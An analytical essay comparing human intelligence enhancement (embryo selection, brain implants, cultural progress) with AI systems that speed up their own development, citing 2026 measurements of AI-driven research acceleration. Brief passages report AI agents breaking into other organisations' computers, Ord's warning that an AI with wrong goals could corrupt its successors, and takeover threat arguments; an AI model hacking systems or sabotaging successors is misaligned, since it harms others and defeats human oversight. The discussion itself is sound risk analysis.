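Brain-computer interfaces have so far gained speed more slowly than Elon Musk forecast. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he expected rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. That July, Neuralink user Noland Arbaugh's best score was 9.51 bits per second, with only about 15 percent of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Over the next 27 months, Neuralink's record rose 19 percent,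 to 11.32. In October 2026 Musk predicted only that the implant would overtake the fastest human speech and typing within a few years.

Brain-computer interfaces might also help people work together. Jones found that inventors work in ever larger teams, and a geneticist and a statistician may spend months learning enough of each other's subjects to collaborate. If linked brains could share understanding without that effort, the gain could far exceed the gain from typing faster, and it would grow with the size of the team. Because some of the teams would be designing implants, this would be an improvement loop in adults, with a cycle of perhaps five to ten years.

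The two halves of the brain are a partial natural precedent for linking brains. They exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres and together produce what feels like a single thinker. Engineers are nowhere near building such a connection between people. In 2019 Rajesh Rao and colleagues linked three people without surgery to play a game resembling Tetris. Two of them could see whether a falling block needed to turn, and each sent a yes or no by looking at one of two flashing lights. Magnetic pulses then made the third person see a flash for yes. The groups chose correctly about 81 percent of the time, but talking would have been faster and more accurate.

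Bostrom gave several reasons for doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is that brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and electrodes can move. A study of people with Parkinson's disease found that those with deep brain implants did worse on some tests of attention, verbal fluency and memory. Such risks may be worth taking to relieve a serious illness, but a healthy person has much more to lose. Bostrom also argued that most of the benefits are available without surgery. People can use their eyes and fingers to get facts and calculations from a computer outside the head, and they can replace it without an operation.

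Bostrom's objection to direct links between minds is more fundamental. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, whereas computers can exchange files because they use the same formats. The cells that respond to "enzyme" in one person's brain have no counterpart at the same place in another's. A direct link would have to translate between them, which language already does. Bostrom also argues that the limit on human intelligence is how quickly the brain can make sense of information, which a faster supply wouldn't change.

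He did consider that the brain might get around this by learning to use the implant, as an infant's brain learns to make sense of signals from the eyes. Engineers would then not have to understand the brain's code. Implant users already do something similar when they stop thinking about their hands and just move the cursor. Whether anyone could learn to use a far richer connection for thinking is an open question. Infants also take years to learn to use their senses, so an implant that depended on such learning might take a long time to become useful, even if it could be manufactured quickly.

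If a person were linked to a very capable AI that did most of the reasoning, and the person approved its conclusions at 10 bits per second, the pair might make discoveries quickly, but the person would think no better without the AI.

### What a test in healthy people would need

A convincing trial would have to separate the effect of the implant from that of the software that comes with it. Someone with an implant and an AI system might well outperform someone with neither, so the comparison group should use the same AI system through a screen, keyboard and microphone. Both groups would need months of practice, followed by unfamiliar problems that take days to solve. The judges should not know who produced which answers, and faster clicking or typing should not count as success.

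The volunteers should also take some of the tests with the implant switched off. If they improve only with it on, the implant is a tool, though possibly a very good one. If they improve with it off, the implant has changed how they think, as a training device might.

The number of volunteers needed depends on the trial's design. Detecting a gain of five IQ points between two separate groups would usually take about 140 people in each, so 140 healthy people would have to undergo brain surgery for an uncertain benefit. Comparing the same people with the implant on and off would take far fewer, about 28 if their scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.8. However, that design can't detect lasting changes, because any lasting gain would also raise the scores with the implant off.

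No ethics committee is likely to approve surgery on healthy volunteers soon, but some people who already have implants could take part in an on-and-off study, solving hard problems with the implant on some days and with a voice-controlled computer on others. The best candidates are people with spinal cord injuries, which leave the parts of the brain used for reasoning intact. People with ALS, the group in Neuralink's new trial, would be less suitable because the disease affects thinking in up to half of them.

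## Whether the human loop is absent, slow or already running

No one selected as an embryo or fitted with an implant has yet gone on to find a better method of enhancement, so none of these routes has completed a loop. This could support the view that humanity has no improvement loop. But people were getting better at research for centuries before any of these methods existed, and the disagreement over whether the loop is absent, slow or already running is mainly about how to interpret that improvement.

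### Brains that stayed the same

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is Yudkowsky's best evidence that the brain's circuitry matters more than anything built on top of it. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their 2008 exchange, he points out that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA and have brains with much the same layout. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. A fairly modest change in circuitry made farming and science possible, and no invention since has changed that circuitry nearly as much.

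Yudkowsky's premise that human brain circuitry has stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years is close to true. The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued that natural selection made some populations more patient and hard-working between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky replies that even if Clark is right, this would have made only small adjustments to existing circuitry. Recent genetic evidence also points to small changes. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants linked to longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people who carried them had fewer children. The decline was about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, whereas a self-improvement loop would need such variants to become more common.

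In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang comes to a similar view by asking what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. He observes that many people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has worked out how to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than raising their own.

Chiang's point holds if he limits it to healthy, well-fed people, but researchers have already improved the thinking of others. Children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria cannot break down an amino acid found in most protein, and without treatment many grow up with IQs below 50. In the 1950s doctors found that a special diet prevents most of the damage if it starts soon after birth, and children treated this way now score close to the average. Iodised salt has prevented similar harm across whole regions, since severe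 iodine deficiency in early life lowers a child's IQ by roughly 12 points. Some of the children helped by these measures must have become researchers themselves, but the measures only bring people up to the normal range.

Yudkowsky accepts that human progress has compounded. With brains held constant, he says, each discovery has led on average to more than one further discovery, so human output has grown exponentially or a little faster. He compares this to owning a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. People have reinvested their discoveries in making more discoveries, but hardly ever in improving the brain that makes them. He therefore finds the loop missing only from the bottom layer, the brain itself, which puts him closer to his critics than he sounds.

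### The long-running loop

Tim Tyler, a reader of the 2008 post, argued that even the bottom layer has been in a loop for millions of years. People choose their partners with their brains, so each generation of brains has helped to shape the next. Yudkowsky answered that this would have required a cavewoman to fall in love with a man because of a mutation in his visual cortex that was useless by itself but would open the way to later improvements. Choosing clever partners strengthens selection for cleverness, but it involves no foresight. Another reader mentioned a bird species in which females preferred long tails until the males could barely fly.

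Even if mate choice counted as a loop, it would be extremely slow. Our ancestors' brain volume roughly tripled over three million years, from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. That is an average gain of about a thousandth of a percent in each of some 110,000 generations.

Culture is a much stronger candidate for a loop that is already running. François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued this in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that brains are only modules in a larger system that has long been improving itself. Chollet thinks people's environment limits what they can do more than their brains do. If so, better schools, instruments and libraries improve the thinker, and the loop has been running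 since people first wrote things down.

He argues that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so one brain in one lifetime evidently can't (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). By the same reasoning, no single brain could design an airliner, yet airliners exist because thousands of people worked on them with tools that earlier people had left behind. The argument is a good reason to treat civilisation as the designer, but it doesn't show that civilisation will fail to design a greater intelligence.

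Chollet also cites children who grew up without human company and never acquired language as a sign of how much intelligence comes from culture. Yudkowsky replies in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that the part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly in the dark, but nobody concludes that light contains the plans for it. Evolution can build a brain that relies on something always present in childhood, so a child's need for culture doesn't reveal how much of intelligence culture supplies. Yudkowsky does agree that civilisation taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

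In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam used Intel as an example of the cultural loop, in a passage the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the last one. Faster chips allow better simulations and let software do more of the design work, so the company's product directly increases its ability to design chips. Naam pointed out that Intel's growth had nevertheless slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that a company like Intel depends on the rest of the world economy for nearly everything it uses. He thinks the question of whether intelligence can explode is therefore the question of whether the whole economy can.

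The engineer Douglas Engelbart also tried to run such a loop on purpose. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing to a thousand amazed professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson, in his book with Yudkowsky, argues that the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving them. A useful tool needs thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users, which one team with a good idea can't supply. By Hanson's count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement among tools have ever substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

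### Measuring the cultural loop

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how strong the feedback is. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half, so growth per researcher has fallen about 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied the ages of innovators, also found a decline, but a much smaller one because he measured research differently.

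Their study of computer chips is almost a direct test of Naam's example. The number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers surely helped, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Drugs followed the same pattern. Research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level.

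Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If better schooling had made all such workers more able, and employers had paid them accordingly, the count would not have changed and the gain would have appeared as more growth per researcher. The result is therefore more telling for an improvement loop, because the figures already include whatever schools, computers and libraries added to researchers' ability over 80 years, and output per researcher still fell.

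The study measures progress in percentages, but 1 percent of a rich economy is a bigger step than 1 percent of a poor one. If the level of technology roughly tripled over the period, the absolute step per researcher fell about 14-fold instead of 41-fold, which is still a steep decline.

To see what this means for a loop, let S be the number of researchers and A the level of technology, and suppose that

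growth rate = k × S / A^β.

Here k is a constant, and β measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth steady forever. Growth per researcher fell by about 5 percent a year while technology rose by about 1.5 percent a year, so β is roughly 3. At β = 3, each doubling of technology makes the next 1 percent gain eight times as hard. For chips, where density rose about 35 percent a year and output per researcher fell about 7 percent, β is only about 0.2.

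With β at 3 and a fixed number of researchers, growth that starts at 1.5 percent a year would fall to about 0.6 percent after 30 years and 0.3 percent after a century. Growth never quite stops, because past discoveries still help with new ones, but each round of the loop adds less than the one before unless the number of researchers grows.

For most of history, the loop itself increased the population. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations have more ideas, including better farming methods that let the same land feed more people. He found that until the 1960s the world population's growth rate rose with its size, making growth super-exponential. The early population figures are guesses, but he also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans reached them thousands of years later, those with more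 land and people generally had more advanced technology.

This is the strongest evidence that humanity has had a self-reinforcing loop, though it produced more people rather than more capable ones. The loop broke down as richer and better-educated parents had fewer children. Population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent. Since then, countries have increased the number of researchers mostly by training a larger share of their people, which they can't do indefinitely.

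### Slow but possible

People who expect a biological loop hope to improve the researchers themselves. *The biological intelligence explosion*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how researchers could edit dozens or hundreds of genes in their own cells, then use their clearer thinking to find the next edits. It says such a loop would level off sooner than one made of machines because skull size is limited, but puts the limit far above present abilities because food is now cheap. A brain that used ten times as much energy would only about double or triple the amount a person needs to eat.

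A reader replied that the brain would also need ten times as much blood, which is more than the heart pumps to the whole body at rest, and would have to shed ten times as much heat. The writer largely conceded. Chalmers had already concluded, similarly, that the speed and design of the remaining biological core will limit an enhanced brain, and he suspects that such enhancement is "at best a first stage".

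His test of whether a method is extendible helps show which routes could get even that far. But a loop needs more than a method that someone can improve. The method must also work on its own products, so that each more intelligent result can be extended in turn. The LessWrong entry *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* comes closer to stating this further condition.

Stimulants, schooling and implants don't pass this test, but genetic methods do, at least until selection has used up the useful variation. A person selected as an embryo can select among her own embryos, so her children build on her genetic gains.

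A loop can pass the test and run in every generation, yet still produce little improvement. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent gain in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However many generations followed, people would never be more than about 21 percent better than at the start. Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow, because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance.

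Nobody can find out which is right without trying the methods on people, which for most of the methods means children. One reader of *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* asked how many babies with mental disorders a project could produce before someone cancelled it. To be 95 percent confident that a method harms fewer than one child in a thousand, researchers would have to find no cases among about 3,000 children, and for harms that appear in adulthood they would have to wait decades. They would have to repeat this for every new version. Another reader added that cautious parents would adopt each version gradually, and that the babies born in any year are few compared with a workforce of billions.

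Pearce hopes that people who edit their own adult genes will avoid these delays by not waiting for trials. His own example shows why that is risky. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning, and the mice learned faster. Later work suggested that they also felt more pain. Pearce imagines someone adding a second edit to dull the pain, but he admits that the complications soon multiply. A hundred edits form 4,950 pairs, and the edits in any pair could interfere with each other. Because people's genes differ, one person's good result is also weak evidence that the same edits will work for someone else.

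### Do more able people find better methods?

Every version of the slow answer assumes that more able people will find better ways of making people more able. In his essay, Chollet denies even that more able people make more discoveries. He wrote that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to make a major contribution to their field than someone with an IQ of 130.

The best evidence against him comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Able 12-year-olds took the mathematics part of the SAT, a test for American university applicants about five years older. The top 1 percent of children all get nearly full marks on an ordinary school test, but their SAT scores vary widely. Psychologists have followed the high scorers ever since.

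In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 members of that top 1 percent after more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, those who had scored higher as children were more likely to have published a scientific paper or obtained a patent. In a 2010 review, Kimberley Robertson and colleagues, including Lubinski and Benbow, found that people in the top quarter of the top 1 percent were several times as likely to have published or patented as people in the bottom quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the two quarters are only about 11 IQ points apart. If ability causes the difference in achievement, even a gain of 5 or 10 points could matter substantially among people who are already very able.

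Some of the difference must have other causes, such as richer parents or the encouragement of being told at 12 that you are exceptional. Philippe Aghion and colleagues partly addressed this by linking Finnish conscripts' intelligence test scores to patent records. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and the pattern held between brothers close in age. Among teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.5 percent more citations in later life. Research ability doesn't seem to level off at an IQ of 130.

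But able people often work outside academic research. In 2014 Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people whom the study had found in the 1970s, by then in middle age. Together they had 7,572 papers and 681 patents. Only 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, while 4.7 percent were senior executives at well-known companies or lawyers at major firms. In 2016 Matthew Makel and colleagues followed up 259 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 as children. By about 40, 37 percent had a doctorate, and 4.3 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university. The groups differ in age and in how the psychologists chose them, so the comparison is rough, but the share with tenure was not much larger in the group with far rarer ability.

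Few of those who do become researchers work on enhancement. UNESCO estimated that the world had nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. Official statistics don't record how many were trying to raise the abilities of healthy people, but 10,000 would be a generous guess. If the top 1 percent of children became tenured researchers at the rate in the 2014 report, and chose subjects in the same proportions as other researchers, about one in 22,000 would become a tenured enhancement researcher. If we include all the fields that might contribute, such as genetics, neuroscience, psychology and education, and assume that they employ a tenth of researchers, the figure rises to about one in 240. An enhancement that plainly worked would attract more people than that, and some enhanced children might take a personal interest in the subject.

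Cleverness may also help less in enhancement research than in other fields. Polygenic scores, for example, have improved mainly through larger samples. An enhanced child would spend only about five years of a 37-year embryo cycle looking for a better method. If she worked twice as fast as today's scientists, the cycle would shorten by 7 percent, to 34.5 years. She might find a much better method instead of finding the same one sooner, and the whole case for a biological loop depends on her doing so. Studies of patents and papers can't test that possibility, because they count discoveries in general rather than improvements in the people who make them.

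### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies what is supposed to be improving itself.

| What counts as the "self" | Who counts it that way | Has it improved itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's machinery for learning | Yudkowsky | Hardly, beyond preventing damage |
| People together with their tools | Naam, some readers of the 2008 post | Yes, with growing effort for each gain |
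| Civilisation as a whole | Chollet, Vinding | Yes, and its growth has not kept accelerating |
| A line of genetically enhanced people | Pearce, *The biological intelligence explosion* | Not yet |

Yudkowsky and Chollet could agree on every row and still disagree about whether humanity improves itself. Culture qualifies as an improvement loop, but a weak one, since nearly all the growth in research over the past century came from adding people, and researchers' gains in ability did not make up for the growing difficulty of their work. The biological loop qualifies only in theory.

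One of the two factual disputes is whether better brains would speed up research much more than better tools have. The gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests that they could, and the evidence from the mathematically precocious children points the same way, though more modestly. But the 20th-century rise in test scores suggests that higher scores may not lead to better research.

The other question is whether any enhancement could outpace the rising difficulty of research. At the rate Bloom and colleagues found, a fixed number of researchers would have to become more than four times as productive in each 30-year cycle to keep growth steady. No method of enhancement comes close, though enhancement research might turn out more like research on computer chips, where difficulty rose much more slowly relative to progress.

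Falling birth rates may help show how much the cultural loop can do without extra people. The number of young adults is already shrinking in China, Japan and much of Europe, so the world can't keep multiplying its researchers as it did in the 20th century. If growth holds up while the number of researchers stays steady, the cultural loop is stronger than the figures since the 1930s suggest. But AI systems will be doing some of the research by then, and it will be hard to separate their contribution from people's.

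## What the comparison with AI shows

AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors, so people can compare the human loop with one that is at least partly running. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company adjusts by training on data. In one round of the AI loop, the current model helps staff find a better design or training method, the company uses that improvement to train a new model, and the new model helps with the next search.

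| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 37 to 42 years from an embryo, perhaps 5 to 10 for a method that works on adults | months for a new model, but anything from seconds to decades for other parts |
| Gain per cycle | 5 to 7 IQ points from embryo selection, if the companies are right | no agreed unit |
| Time to test a change | about 7 years for an intelligence test, about 40 for research ability | days for test scores, months for the effect on research |
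| Copying a gain to all workers | about 40 years, as older researchers retire | days |
| Undoing a mistake | usually impossible | go back to the older model, unless the harm has spread |
| Who may be experimented on | consenting adults, and children within strict limits | any model, mostly under the company's own rules |

AI cycle times vary so much because each part of a system has its own loop. Ord gives decades for a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for a better scaffold, which is the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Work on the three models probably overlapped,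 so a round could take longer than the month or two these dates suggest.

The biggest difference between the two loops is that AI can be copied. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, each a copy of a model working through a task, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August. If the company gave them all a model that was 10 percent better, their average would rise by 10 percent that week. Making newly trained human researchers 10 percent better would raise the average across all researchers by a quarter of a percentage point a year, after a wait of three decades. But the 30,000 copies share blind spots, whereas enhanced people would still differ from one another.

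A company can replace a bad model with the previous one in an afternoon, but nobody can take back a genetic variant chosen for a child, who may pass it on. AI mistakes can still be permanent. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. Switching off a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already done, such as when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026.

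Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, medical ethics has required researchers to get voluntary consent from the people they experiment on, which an embryo can't give. American federal rules generally allow research that exposes children to more than a slight risk only if the child might benefit directly, and nobody has settled whether a few extra IQ points would count. AI developers can train thousands of variants of a model and delete the failures without anyone's consent, though that could change if people came to believe that AI systems had interests.

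### The same gain on a shorter cycle

If each 30-year cycle makes human researchers 10 percent better, their ability doubles in about 218 years. For AI with a six-month cycle and the same gain per cycle, Ord's formula gives a doubling time of 0.5 / 0.1375, or about 3.6 years. In 30 years, the AI loop would run 60 times and multiply ability by about 300, while the human loop would run once and increase ability by 10 percent.

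The six-month cycle is an assumption. A two-year cycle would double ability in about 14.5 years, still fifteen times as fast as the human example. The 10 percent gain per cycle may also be wrong, and it is unlikely to stay constant.

Suppose that the first cycle adds 10 percent and that each later gain is 5 percent smaller than the one before, so the second adds 9.5 percent and the third about 9 percent. Ability would never rise above about seven times its starting level. A shorter cycle would make ability approach that limit sooner but wouldn't raise the limit. Ability would reach half of the limit after 20 cycles, which is 10 years for the AI loop and 600 for the human one.

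### Arguing from human history

Sceptics often argue that people have been improving themselves for thousands of years without an explosion, so AI will not improve explosively either. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, gives several examples. Teachers train other teachers, but teaching has not spiralled into brilliance, and evolution has improved its own mechanisms without running out of control.

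The essay explains this with the example of a factory that spends $10 million a year on making its product. It spends $5 million on research and finds a process that is 3 percent more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the savings can fund some further research but not an accelerating series of improvements. The essay leaves open whether AI would be different.

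How much the argument proves depends on whether the human loop is absent, slow or already running through culture. If it is absent, as Yudkowsky holds, history contains no case of thinkers redesigning themselves and so no example of what would follow. A sceptic could count the absence itself as evidence, because clever people have had a long time to improve the brain and have failed, but much of that failure comes from the differences in the table. Nobody designed the brain, researchers may not freely experiment on it, and each result takes decades, whereas AI developers can change any weight in a model and test the result within days.

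If the biological loop is possible but slow, nobody has completed a round yet. We would then expect no explosion by 2026 whether the gains would eventually grow or die away, so we can't infer from its absence which would happen. We can infer even less about a loop sixty times as fast.

The argument is strong only if the human loop includes cultural improvements, because those have centuries of results. Research productivity has fallen steeply even as researchers gained better schools, instruments and computers, and AI research might well get harder in the same way. But the two loops get their researchers differently, and that could matter just as much.

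The earlier formula for growth in technology was k × S / A^β, where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and β measures how fast progress gets harder. A discovery in physics does not create more physicists. A discovery that lets AI models run on half the computing power does create more AI researchers, because the same computers can then run twice as many of them. Ord describes models of AI research that use this fact. If C is the amount of computing power and A is now the efficiency of the AI, the number of AI researchers is C × A, and

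growth rate = k × C × A / A^β = k × C × A^(1 − β).

With C fixed, growth slows if β is more than 1 and speeds up if β is less than 1. For the American economy as a whole, β was about 3, so each doubling of A would cut the growth rate to a quarter. For computer chips, β was about 0.2, so each doubling of A would make growth about 74 percent faster. The threshold is somewhat below 1, because doubling the number of researchers working at once leads them to duplicate some of each other's work. The formula also assumes that AI does all the research and that the results take effect immediately.

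Human history contains one loop of this kind, which Michael Kremer described, in which better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas. It broke down when parents began to have fewer children, which is not a problem for AI. So the history that sceptics cite is evidence of diminishing returns per researcher, but it also includes a long period of acceleration while this loop was running.

### What slows the AI loop

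An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for training runs, which can take months. It also needs computers to test its ideas, and having more ideas doesn't increase the number of computers. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites an estimate that staff made up only 18 percent of the cost of training a leading model at the time, and hardware made up nearly all the rest. Replacing every employee with free AI would therefore have cut the cost by at most 18 percent.

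People also remain in the process. According to the essay, if AI does half of the tasks in AI research at no cost, the effect is like doubling the staff, and if it does 90 percent, the effect is like multiplying the staff by ten. By the same logic, if people had to check a tenth of the work at today's speed, the whole process could never run more than ten times as fast. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic also says that shortages of energy and chips could flatten its progress, but considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening yet.

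Making chips is the slowest part of the AI improvement loop. AI can improve a chip's design in weeks, but a factory takes years to build, and the next generation of chip-printing machines may take decades. Ord expects every kind of AI loop to have a minimum cycle time. The fastest loops, such as a model rewriting its own scaffold, affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. A minimum cycle time rules out singular growth for AI, just as the time children take to grow up rules it out for people.

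Ord thinks growth might therefore go through several phases. Progress starts at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycle time falls and growth is super-exponential. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady rate, and it levels off when the improvements run out. This is much less dramatic than a singularity, but not necessarily safer. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would happen every year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

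### Measurements from late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index rates tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj reports that by August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

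The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. A company could hand many tasks to AI without its models improving any faster, if people or computers were holding up the remaining tasks. In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, but it did not yet claim a sustained doubling.

The best outside evidence came two months later from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the details in Spanish). The central figure comes from an index that combines many tests. METR was confident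 that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The number warrants caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike most research. The starting period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was.

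Outsiders can't check the result either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

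Unreleased models account for some of the rise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including internal models makes that harder to believe and raised an earlier company estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that AI must be making individual researchers far more than twice as productive. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments.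 If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic employees also told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This seems to support Cotra's figure, but METR considered the replies very weak evidence because people answered quickly in informal polls, and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

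*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead attributes much of the acceleration to computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but experiments need computing power too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had more ideas worth testing would have a strong incentive to buy more of it. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power of 0.45. Doubling both would double the pace, while doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent. On this reading, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

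This disagreement matters for the loop because computing power costs money. If much of the acceleration comes from buying more computers, AI research looks a little like human research in the 20th century, which kept up its pace by adding researchers. The loop would then depend on investors as well as on its own discoveries.

A doubled pace also doesn't prove compounding, because a one-off gain, such as one from a single better drug, would look the same. To show compounding, Anthropic would have to show that faster progress produced models that sped up research further. METR thought that AI's contribution had grown over time, which is some evidence of this. Cotra adds that because discoveries get harder, even a steady doubled pace requires AI to help more and more. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and said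 that its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. This evidence covers one company and a single year of data.

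### A race with different starting points

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would start research in about 2058. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Companies often miss such targets, and this one serves OpenAI's interests. But even if the remaining work took twenty times as long as OpenAI expects, it would finish in 2053, about five years before the child started research.

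Cotra's forecast is more extreme. She calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Any of the limits on the AI loop could make her forecast wrong by years or decades. Human enhancement would outpace AI only if that forecast were wrong by more than 30 years, or if a method that worked on adults arrived soon.

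AI could speed up the biological research. It might find better polygenic scores, work out how cells in the ovary signal to a growing egg, or design a way to deliver gene editors to the brain, but it can't shorten childhood. Even if AI eliminated the 5 to 10 years that an enhanced scientist would spend looking for a better method, the embryo cycle would still take about 32 years.

The loop would also stop depending on enhanced people, because AI would find the next method while the enhanced children were still at school. People would still benefit from each improvement, as patients benefit from drugs they did not invent.

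### Enhancing people first

Yudkowsky wants to stop the AI improvement loop to allow time for the human one. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, enforced through controls on advanced chips. Yudkowsky has argued for several years that such a halt should be used to make some humans intelligent enough to work out how to build powerful AI safely.

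The argument starts from the claim that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone if its goals were even slightly wrong. Nobody could correct the error afterwards, so the method for setting its goals has to work the first time. Yudkowsky believes today's researchers are not good enough to manage this, mainly because they can't tell in advance which of their own ideas will fail. More able people might be good enough. They would also have human brains and upbringings, so their motives should be easier to understand than an AI's.

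The slowness of the human loop is an advantage in this plan. A harmful enhancement method would affect a few children at first, and doctors would have years to notice the harm before anyone extended the method to millions. Ord lists the loss of such opportunities among the dangers of the AI loop, because larger jumps between models leave society less time to learn from the harm that weaker models do.

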